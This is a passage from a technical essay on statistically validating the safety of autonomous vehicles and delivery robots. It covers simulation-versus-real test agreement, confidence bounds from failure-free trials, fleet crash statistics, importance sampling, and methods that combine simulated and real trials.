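In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real tests of a full-size car. They built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated the car turning right as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The cases differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre, and it failed to do so in 2% of 1,294 simulated cases.

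They then chose seven cases for the track: two simulated failures, three passes close to failures, and two comfortable passes. Over 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy, the real car violated the requirement in 5 of the 8 runs of the simulated failures and hit the dummy once. It also violated the requirement in 1 of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation. In that run it came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

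The simulator predicted five of the six violations on the track. But cases that failed in simulation made up a third of the track runs, compared with 2% of all the simulated cases. If the real failure rates (5 in 8 for simulated failures and 1 in 15 for simulated passes) held for all 1,294 cases, the simulator would have caught only about one real failure in six. This estimate is very rough, because it depends on a single violation in a case that the team had picked for being close to failure. It still shows that paired trials have to include many cases that pass in simulation, because a company that tests only its simulated failures on the track can count false alarms but can't find the failures its simulator missed.

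The same case can also turn out differently each time. In five track runs of one case, the smallest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. A single disagreement between simulation and track may therefore be chance, so engineers have to repeat each case in both environments to find out how often it fails in each. This takes a lot of work on a track, where Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs.

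Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) completed 642 runs in *Mind the Gap!* by using a one-sixteenth-scale car and its digital twin. Three neural networks each had to keep the car in its lane for one lap while software degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and brightness changes. The car failed 197 of 285 such laps in simulation and 206 of 285 in reality.

The totals are similar, but the causes and severity of the failures differed more. Changes in brightness, contrast or saturation caused 27 failures in simulation and 38 in reality, whereas lower image resolution caused 15 in simulation and 10 in reality. The real failures were worse, because the car left the track for good in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. Stocco and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker calculates to make a network steer wrongly. Under these,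 one network failed 8 of 12 laps in simulation but none in reality, so all eight failures were false alarms.

However, the researchers trained a separate copy of each network for each environment, so some of the differences may come from the networks and not the simulator. A company validating its robot would have to run exactly the same policy in simulation and in the real world.

### Measures of agreement

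Researchers usually summarise paired results with a few numbers. Unlike the performance gap, the mean bias error shows whether the simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robots with a learned simulator, defines it over N paired evaluations as

$$\text{MBE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i)$$

where $S_i$ is a simulated success rate and $R_i$ the matching real one. A positive value means the simulator is optimistic on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a simulator that is 20 percentage points too high for one policy and 20 too low for another has a mean bias error of zero.

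Trajectory error compares the paths that the simulated and real robots take. Fremont and colleagues measured the average deviation along the path and the Skorokhod distance, which is the worst deviation in space or time. A limit on the worst deviation could support a guarantee about the real robot. If the real delivery robot always stopped within 0.2 metres of its simulated stopping point, a simulated stop 0.7 metres short would guarantee a real one at least half a metre short. But in the four track runs with accurate position data, the Skorokhod distance was between 5 and 11 (in metres or seconds), which is far too large to support such a guarantee. Even repeated simulations of the same case differed by 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

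How much trajectory error matters depends on the policy. The late-braking robot described earlier stops 0.52 metres short in simulation, so a 3-centimetre error is enough to change whether it passes. The robot that brakes at two metres stops about 1.6 metres short, so even a one-metre error would not change the result.

Other measures compare several policies at once. Pearson's correlation coefficient r shows how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, which *H2RBench* (2026) reports for robots that learn from human demonstrations, considers only the order. If no scores are tied, it is

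$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Mistakes in the order matter more when the policies differ a lot. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes, therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation:

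$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, this metric finds all the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences across all policies. If there are only two policies and the simulator swaps them, the violation is 1 percentage point when their real success rates are 80% and 79%, and 40 points when they are 80% and 40%.

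### Choosing the best policy does not validate it

Suppose the company tests four policies and records how often each one stops too close to a pedestrian:

| Policy | Simulated failures per 10,000 encounters | Real failures per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 5 | 500 |
| D | 10 | 1,000 |

Both correlations are exactly 1 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0. The company would correctly choose policy A, but it would also believe that A fails once in 10,000 encounters, when A actually fails once in 100. Someone who knew about this factor of 100 could correct for it, but measuring the factor takes real trials, and it might be different for the next policy.

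Pooling several tasks can make a correlation look better than it is. Suppose that on an easy task, two policies succeed 95% and 90% of the time in reality but 90% and 95% in simulation. On a hard task, the real rates are 25% and 20%, and the simulated ones are 20% and 25%. Across all four pairs, Pearson's r is 0.99 because the simulated rates reflect which task is harder, even though they rank the two policies in the wrong order on both tasks. A correlation can also look worse than it is. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson's r can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

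With these limits in mind, recent evidence that simulators can predict how well robots handle objects is impressive. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four policies on three tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. The simulator also predicted the rates themselves fairly well, not only their order.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) evaluated robot policies on soft objects, which simulators have traditionally handled badly. One toy-packing policy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so engineers could have used the simulator to decide when to stop training. Some other policies had different success rates in simulation and reality, but the two rates rose and fell together.

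Learned simulators, in which a neural network predicts the results of the robot's actions, are also doing well. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile, with 20 starting positions per task. It found strong positive correlations between simulated and real performance on all four tasks. The starting positions came from the range of situations in the simulator's training data, so the result doesn't show how well the simulator would do in unfamiliar ones.

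*X2Real* (2026) copied a real test booth into simulation and tested a policy trained without simulated data, so it can't have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 over all tasks.

There is a good argument for trusting simulators like these over a small real test. If a policy's true success rate is 70%, the result of 20 real trials will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A simulator with a bias of 5 points that runs thousands of trials is about as accurate as 84 real trials. It can also repeat identical conditions for every policy, which is hard to do when people set out objects by hand. The real scores in these studies are also noisy, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. A company with 50 versions of a policy should probably compare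 them in a well-tested simulator and test only the best few on real streets.

The evidence is uneven, though. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its policy rankings with real-world results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and the real world, and a third failed in both. The paper explains that accurately recreating many scenes in the real world would be very difficult, and that the system is meant to avoid such tests.

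The most relevant results for safety come from *MANIGUARD* (2026), which tested three policies on a robot arm among clutter and in a cabinet. Each of the twelve combinations of policy and setting was run 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in all four settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. When one policy had a higher violation rate than another in simulation, it also had a higher rate in reality in two of six cases.

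If the twelve points are independent, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship may still exist. The simulator did reproduce the kinds of violation seen in reality. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it, both in simulation and in reality. Engineers could have found that defect without a real robot, but they could not have estimated how often it would happen.

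Simulated and real tests can also give the same verdict for different reasons. On one task in *X2Real*, the policy succeeded in 80% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones, "but in different ways". Similarly, a simulated delivery robot might stop because it detected a pedestrian, while the real one stops because it is stuck against a kerb. The company would count this as agreement, but at a lower kerb the real robot might not stop for the pedestrian.

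Most of these manipulation studies also concern policies that fail fairly often. A simulator with a bias of 5 percentage points can still be useful for comparing rates of 70% and 50%, but it can't confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000.

### Making parts of the test real

Engineers don't have to choose between a pure simulation and a street full of pedestrians. They can replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones step by step:

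| Test mode | What is real | What is still simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Computer hardware, sensors, vehicle, surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also some hardware, such as the onboard computer | Sensor input, vehicle motion, surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Also the motors, brakes, tyres and ground | Sensor input and the obstacles it shows |
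| Mixed reality | Also the sensors' view of the actual surroundings | Added obstacles, vehicles or people |
| Full real test | Everything, though people may be dummies | Nothing |

For the delivery robot, hardware-in-the-loop testing could reveal that the onboard computer takes 0.1 seconds too long to issue a braking command. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing would also reveal that the brakes are weak when the battery is full. In mixed-reality testing, low sun could dazzle the real camera while a simulated child runs out, without putting a real child at risk. But if the simulated child always steps aside, the creeping robot will still pass the test.

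The names of these modes are only a rough guide. Stocco and colleagues, for example, call driving a real car on a real track "hardware-in-the-loop". Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping study therefore records separately how each experiment provides the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, and the vehicle's position estimate, motion, and control computer and software.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a small car in four of these modes, leaving out hardware-in-the-loop. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, motion-capture cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second, and the simulator drew the car's view from there. The driving software steered the real car using this simulated view. In mixed reality, the simulator drew only selected objects, such as obstacles, and the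 software pasted them into the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the software kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel.

The car had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles. One driving system was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other had separate parts that located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road:

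| Test | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, different room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course neither system failed in any mode, and the depth-sensor system also passed every test in the different room.

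On the harder course, the same simulator predicted too many failures for the camera system and too few for the depth-sensor system. When the team moved the camera system to a room it had not seen in training, the simulator predicted too few failures for that system as well. A fixed safety margin can't correct a simulator that overestimates failures in one room and underestimates them in another.

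Using the real vehicle removed most of the error in how the car moved. On sharp turns, the average deviation from the real path fell from 0.38 metres to 0.01. But the camera system failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs on the harder course because its camera images were still artificial. For the depth-sensor system, the team traced the failures by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the real failures had come from perception.

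With so few runs, the difference between two failures in eight and four in eight could easily be chance, though five out of five against none out of five would be very unlikely if the two modes had the same failure rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that the car was small, the courses simple and the simulator's graphics not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. Mixed reality also has errors. When the team placed two obstacles 40 centimetres from the car, the pasted obstacles overlapped well with the real ones (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the overlap was only 0.29 at 160 centimetres, and a full-size car has to react to obstacles much further away than that.

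The study recommends software-in-the-loop tests for early, broad coverage, vehicle-in-the-loop for refining control, and mixed reality for perception. It also proposes replaying critical cases from pure simulation with the real vehicle, which would expose false alarms at little risk. To find where the simulation gives false confidence, the company would also have to replay cases that its simulated robot passed. There are far more of those, so a random sample would be a sensible start.

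### What driving researchers measure

The mapping study shows that researchers rarely trace an error through to the test verdict. Of its 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Lambertenghi and colleagues group the main metrics into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one family. Nine of those cover at least three families, and three cover all four.

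A simulator error affects a safety claim through a chain of events. For example, an unrealistic shadow may change what the detector reports, which may change when the robot brakes, which may change whether it stops in time. A study that compares only images can't show whether the shadow affects braking.

The figure of 61 is only a rough indicator of quality. A study could report metrics from two families without connecting them, and a study that compared only collisions might be exactly what a safety engineer needs. But safety outcomes appear in only 34 studies, compared with 107 for sensor metrics, and just eight studies report a pass/fail rate or how often a human driver had to take over. Four in five studies report no public code, data or other material, so outsiders usually can't work out the missing figures.

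Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public sets of paired trials that report all four outcomes and separate routine cases from those near the pass mark. Routine cases can make a simulator look better than it is. If a delivery robot brakes two metres from every pedestrian, it passes on wet leaves both in simulation and in reality, even though the simulator is wrong about the grip. The company would discover the error only when a pedestrian steps out closer to the robot.

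Paired trials can also go out of date. A later change to the simulator, the policy or the robot may alter which failures the simulator misses. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which claims each change affects and collecting new pairs for those. After fitting new brake pads, for example, the company would need new stopping trials but could probably keep its evidence on whether the camera detects pedestrians.

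## How many real trials a safety claim needs

No number of tests can confirm the city's half-metre condition as written, because it covers *any* pedestrian who steps into the robot's path. Even after a thousand successful stops, the robot could fail the next time. To make the condition testable, the city and the company have to agree on an event, a rate, the conditions of use and a confidence level.

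The event is a failure in which the robot stops less than half a metre from the pedestrian or hits them. Suppose the city accepts one such failure in 10,000 encounters. An adult stepped out 40 times in the company's 500 street deliveries, so this limit equals about one failure in 125,000 deliveries, and the unit has to be specified in the agreement. The conditions might be the licensed pavements, by day and night, in any weather except ice, with adults, children and wheelchair users in the proportions found there. A confidence level of 95% means that a robot worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A robot that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

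### Trials without a failure

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is $(1-p)^n$. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

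| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (one in 10,000) |

Robotics papers commonly report twenty trials. Even if all twenty succeed, they therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. The 40 daylight stops in the company's own deliveries can't rule out a failure rate of 7%.

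Meeting the city's limit takes about 30,000 trials. Fremont and colleagues managed around 25 track runs in half a day, and at that pace the trials would take 600 full working days, not counting the time to set up each scenario. Lowering the confidence level to 50% would cut the number of trials to about 6,900, and raising it to 99% would increase it to about 46,000.

A robot that meets the safety limit can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To be likely to pass, a robot has to be much safer than the limit requires. With a true failure rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, its chance of passing is 74%.

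### What one failure changes

With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

For large n, one failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n, two raise it to 6.30/n and three to 7.75/n. One failure in 20 trials gives a bound of 21.6%, and one in 300 gives about 1.6%. Confirming the city's limit with one failure allowed takes about 47,400 trials.

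The company has to choose between these tests before it starts. Suppose it plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, warn that bounds of this kind become invalid if the company makes extra checks of the data or lets the results determine when it stops. They describe an alternative that works like a series of bets. To test the claim that the failure rate is p or higher, a gambler starts with one coin and, before each trial, bets part of the money on success, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly p. If the claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach 20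 coins, the company can reject the claim, however many times it has checked the data.

A gambler who stakes everything on each trial gets the zero-failure bound again, because each success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) and the first failure loses all of it. A gambler who stakes half each time needs about 60,000 trials without a failure to reject a failure rate of one in 10,000, and each failure adds about 14,000 more. That is a lot of extra trials in return for being able to stop at any time. Better-chosen stakes reduce the number, and Chen and Weng use simulators to choose them, though only real outcomes change the gambler's money.

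### The calculation for road deaths

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, made well known the argument that test driving is not enough to prove a car's safety in advance. They treated each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the zero-failure formula a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. When they wrote the report, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

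This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. A comparison that accounted for this would take even longer. A regulator willing to accept cars slightly less safe than human drivers could require fewer miles.

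Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate, and 161 million miles of driving would usually be enough to show a 20% improvement.

### What the fleets had driven by late 2026

The largest driverless fleets have now passed or come close to that last figure, but they did so while carrying paying passengers. *Waymo Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Baidu (2026) reported in August that its Apollo Go cars had driven over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) fully driverless. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a news report on Baidu's third-quarter results, gives Apollo Go's total as more than 390 million autonomous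 kilometres by the end of October, but this figure doesn't separate driverless kilometres from the rest.

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to support a claim about injuries. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have been in about 58. Even the 95% upper bound for three events, 7.75, is only about 13% of the human figure.

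The comparison involves some judgement. Waymo counts all its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police data for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, weighted by where its cars drive. It raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but it does not adjust the rate for serious injuries. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted a broader range of crashes than Waymo does, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

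The same data provide weaker evidence when divided by city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles and lists a reduction of 100%. The zero-failure bound for that distance is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of death rates. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark of 1.09. But *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, two of them before the end of June, in San Francisco and Arizona. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three. If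 crashes are counted regardless of fault, as Waymo does elsewhere, two deaths raise the upper bound to 2.3. The benchmark is rough because it covers every kind of American road in 2013.

A car that caused 80% fewer deaths could demonstrate its safety in far fewer miles than the 11 billion Kalra and Paddock's estimate suggests. It would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could cover that distance within a few years. Driving still can't prove safety before release, because the cars are collecting these miles on public streets.

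Baidu's published record supports a weaker safety claim. Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, but doesn't say whether it counts airbags in any vehicle or only its own, or how often airbags deploy in human-driven cars on the same streets. Waymo's figures work out at one deployment per 5.5 million kilometres if airbags in any vehicle count, and one per 32 million if only its own do. Baidu's figure lies between the two, so it can't show which fleet is safer.

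### Rare failures in simulation

Simulation can provide some safety evidence without that many real trials. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each simulation with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it doesn't cover crashes that only a machine would cause, because the reconstructed cases included none.

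To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to simulate encounters in their ordinary proportions, and most of those runs produce no failures. Suppose the delivery robot brakes 1.625 metres from a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, and the simulator draws the deceleration the pavement allows, *a*, from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The robot stops too close whenever *a* is below 1 m/s², which is four standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000. We can look up that probability in this example, but with hundreds of random variables the engineers would have to estimate it by running the simulator. For a failure this rare, getting the standard error down to 10% of the failure rate would take about 3.2 million ordinary runs.

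Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The engineers replace the original distribution f with a new one, g, centred where failures begin. Here g has a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation. They draw, say, 10,000 pavements from g and run the robot on each, and it fails about half the time. (A draw below zero counts as a failure to stop.) They then give each failure an importance weight f(a)/g(a), as in the reweighting of simulated training examples, and divide the sum of the weights by the number of runs:

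$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(a_i)}{g(a_i)},\qquad \frac{f(a)}{g(a)}=e^{8(a-2)}$$

A failure at 0.8 m/s² counts as 0.00007 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 runs its standard error is about 2%. Ordinary simulation would need around 70 million runs to reach the same standard error.

In a complicated simulator, nobody knows in advance where to centre g. An adaptive search can find a suitable centre by running a few thousand encounters, moving the sampling distribution towards the 10% that came closest to failing, and repeating until failures are common. Because this process deliberately oversamples failures, the final runs still need their weights to estimate the failure rate. The search can also settle on one kind of failure and miss another. If low sun on dry pavements also blinds the camera, a search that has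 moved to slippery pavements will hardly ever sample those conditions, and the estimated failure rate will be too low even though its calculated error is small.

Even when all of this works, it estimates the simulator's failure rate. The error in the real rate has two parts:

$$\hat p-p_{\text{real}}=(\hat p-p_{\text{sim}})+(p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{real}})$$

More runs reduce the first part but not the second. In the example, the estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 is well within the city's limit. If the real mean deceleration is 2.8 m/s² instead of 3, the real failure rate is 16 in 100,000, which is five times as high and over the limit.

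A hundred real braking tests would measure the mean to within about 0.1 m/s² and reveal that mistake. But the failure rate depends mostly on the slipperiest pavements, and the normal distribution was only an assumption about them. If one pavement in 2,000 is so slippery that deceleration falls below 1 m/s², the robot fails at least 50 times in 100,000, and a hundred braking tests would have a 95% chance of missing all such pavements. The simulated failure rate also depends on the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, though each could have produced a very precise failure rate.

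### What breaks the calculation

All of the bounds for real trials assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the company makes 300 successful stops, ten on each of 30 pavements. If the pavement alone decides whether the robot stops in time, the other nine stops add nothing, and the company has 30 trials. The bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians use a rule of thumb for the effective number of trials:

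$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of trials per pavement and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 stops provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 5%. The company can't estimate ρ from a record without failures, so it has to argue for a value or, better, use each pavement once. Robots in a fleet also share software, maps and often a batch of brake pads, so a single defect can affect all of them in the same week.

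The trials also have to match the conditions of use. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) noted that the bound read from Kalra and Paddock's graph holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. Suppose the delivery robot makes 30,000 perfect stops on dry summer pavements, but fails once in 50 on wet leaves, which account for 5% of encounters over the year. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the limit. A representative test of the same size would include about 1,500 stops on wet leaves and would almost certainly reveal the problem.

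Fleet records have the same limitation. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, with few freeway miles so far and no appreciable snow, and it can't adjust for time of day because there are no suitable data on when people drive. Tesla recently extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and the Los Angeles Times quotes Elon Musk explaining that the company was still working on the problem of pets that are hard to see at night. Miles driven before 11 p.m. provide little evidence about how safely the cars would drive later at night.

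Software changes between trials are harder to avoid, because a company that finds a fault will want to fix it. Suppose 30,000 stops without a failure are spread evenly over ten software releases. The bound of one in 10,000 then applies to the average failure rate across releases. The latest release has only 3,000 trials of its own, so its bound is one in 1,000. Waymo pools its releases in most of its analyses because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. Its record is strong evidence that its development and review process has worked, but weaker evidence that the latest release is safe.

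Starting again from zero after every update would be too strict, though, if engineers have good reason to think the new release resembles the old one. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's mailing-list post, makes a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody would build a car without extensive precautions, so the useful calculation is how much driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose the company's engineers are 90% sure that the new release fails once in 100,000 encounters, and assign the remaining 10% to a serious fault that makes it fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the serious fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%.

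Running 3,000 trials instead of 30,000 is enough only if the engineers are right that the release's failure rate doesn't lie between those two rates. A release that fails once in 5,000 encounters, twice the city's limit, would pass the same 3,000 trials 55% of the time. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it.

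## Combining simulated and real trials in one estimate

Staging 30,000 real encounters would take the company 600 working days, while its simulator might run that many in an afternoon, so the company would like to replace some real trials with simulated ones. Several statistical methods allow this, most of them without assuming that the simulator is accurate. They can reduce the number of real trials by a useful share for estimating an ordinary success rate, but by almost nothing for estimating the rate of rare failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

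### Correcting a simulated average

Prediction-powered inference combines many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. For example, a neural network might classify a large collection of galaxy images while astronomers check a small random sample by eye. The network's labels give a first estimate of how many galaxies are spirals, and the checked images show how far off it is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots with a method called SureSim, in which simulated trials are the predictions.

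Suppose the company wants to know how often its robot gets across a crowded market square without an operator's help. It runs 40 paired trials:

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

It simulates 2,000 more crossings, and 90% of them succeed. In the paired trials, the success rate was 87.5% in simulation and 75% in reality, so the simulator overstated the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 77.5%.

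In symbols, let $Y_i$ and $f_i$ be the real and simulated results of pair i (1 for success and 0 for failure), and let $f'_j$ be the results of the N further simulations. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Badithela and colleagues call the second part the rectifier. The simulator's success rate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, and the estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is. (SureSim's main version includes the paired simulations in the first average, which makes almost no difference here.)

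Being right on average is not enough, because the 40 pairs measure the bias only roughly. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

The difference $Y-f$ is −1 in six pairs, +1 in one pair and 0 in the other 33, so its variance is $7/40-0.125^2$, or about 0.159. The combined estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.159/40+0.09/2000}$, or about 0.063. The 40 real trials alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/40}$, or about 0.068, so adding the 2,000 simulations reduces the standard error about as much as six or seven more real trials would.

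Suppose instead that 10 crossings had succeeded only in simulation and 5 only in reality. The totals would still be 35 and 30, and the estimate would still be 77.5%, but its standard error would be about 0.095. The company would have done better to ignore the simulations, since 21 real trials alone are about as accurate. Even 7 successes only in simulation and 2 only in reality would have been too many disagreements. The simulator's overall success rate is the same in all these cases, so its usefulness depends on whether it gets individual crossings right.

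These standard errors are normal approximations, which treat an average as if it followed a bell curve. This is reasonable for large samples but can be misleading for small ones. SureSim instead uses finite-sample intervals, which keep their stated confidence level for any number of trials, as long as every score lies between known limits.

### What SureSim requires and what it saved

To form a pair, engineers have to rebuild each real test in the simulator, with the same objects in the same places. They also have to sample all the test cases, whether paired or only simulated, at random from the conditions in which the robot will work, and then choose at random which ones to run for real.

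Suppose the simulator is too optimistic by 5 percentage points in daylight and by 25 at night, and half of all crossings happen at night. The overall bias is then 15 points. If the company runs its real trials only in daylight, it will subtract 5 points, and the estimate will be 10 points too high. Running more simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. In simulation they reproduced the arm, the cameras and the texture of the table. For each real starting position, they averaged the results from 20 slightly shifted ones in simulation, because a single simulated run can succeed or fail by luck.

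The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for its average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach this precision than real trials alone would have. For a second, general-purpose policy, the reduction was just over 20%, so the paper's headline figure is 20–25% fewer real trials.

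Under the normal approximation, the interval for the first policy would have been about a quarter narrower, but it was actually 14% narrower. Part of the reason is probably that the corrections can take more extreme values than the scores, and a finite-sample interval has to allow for extreme values that haven't appeared yet.

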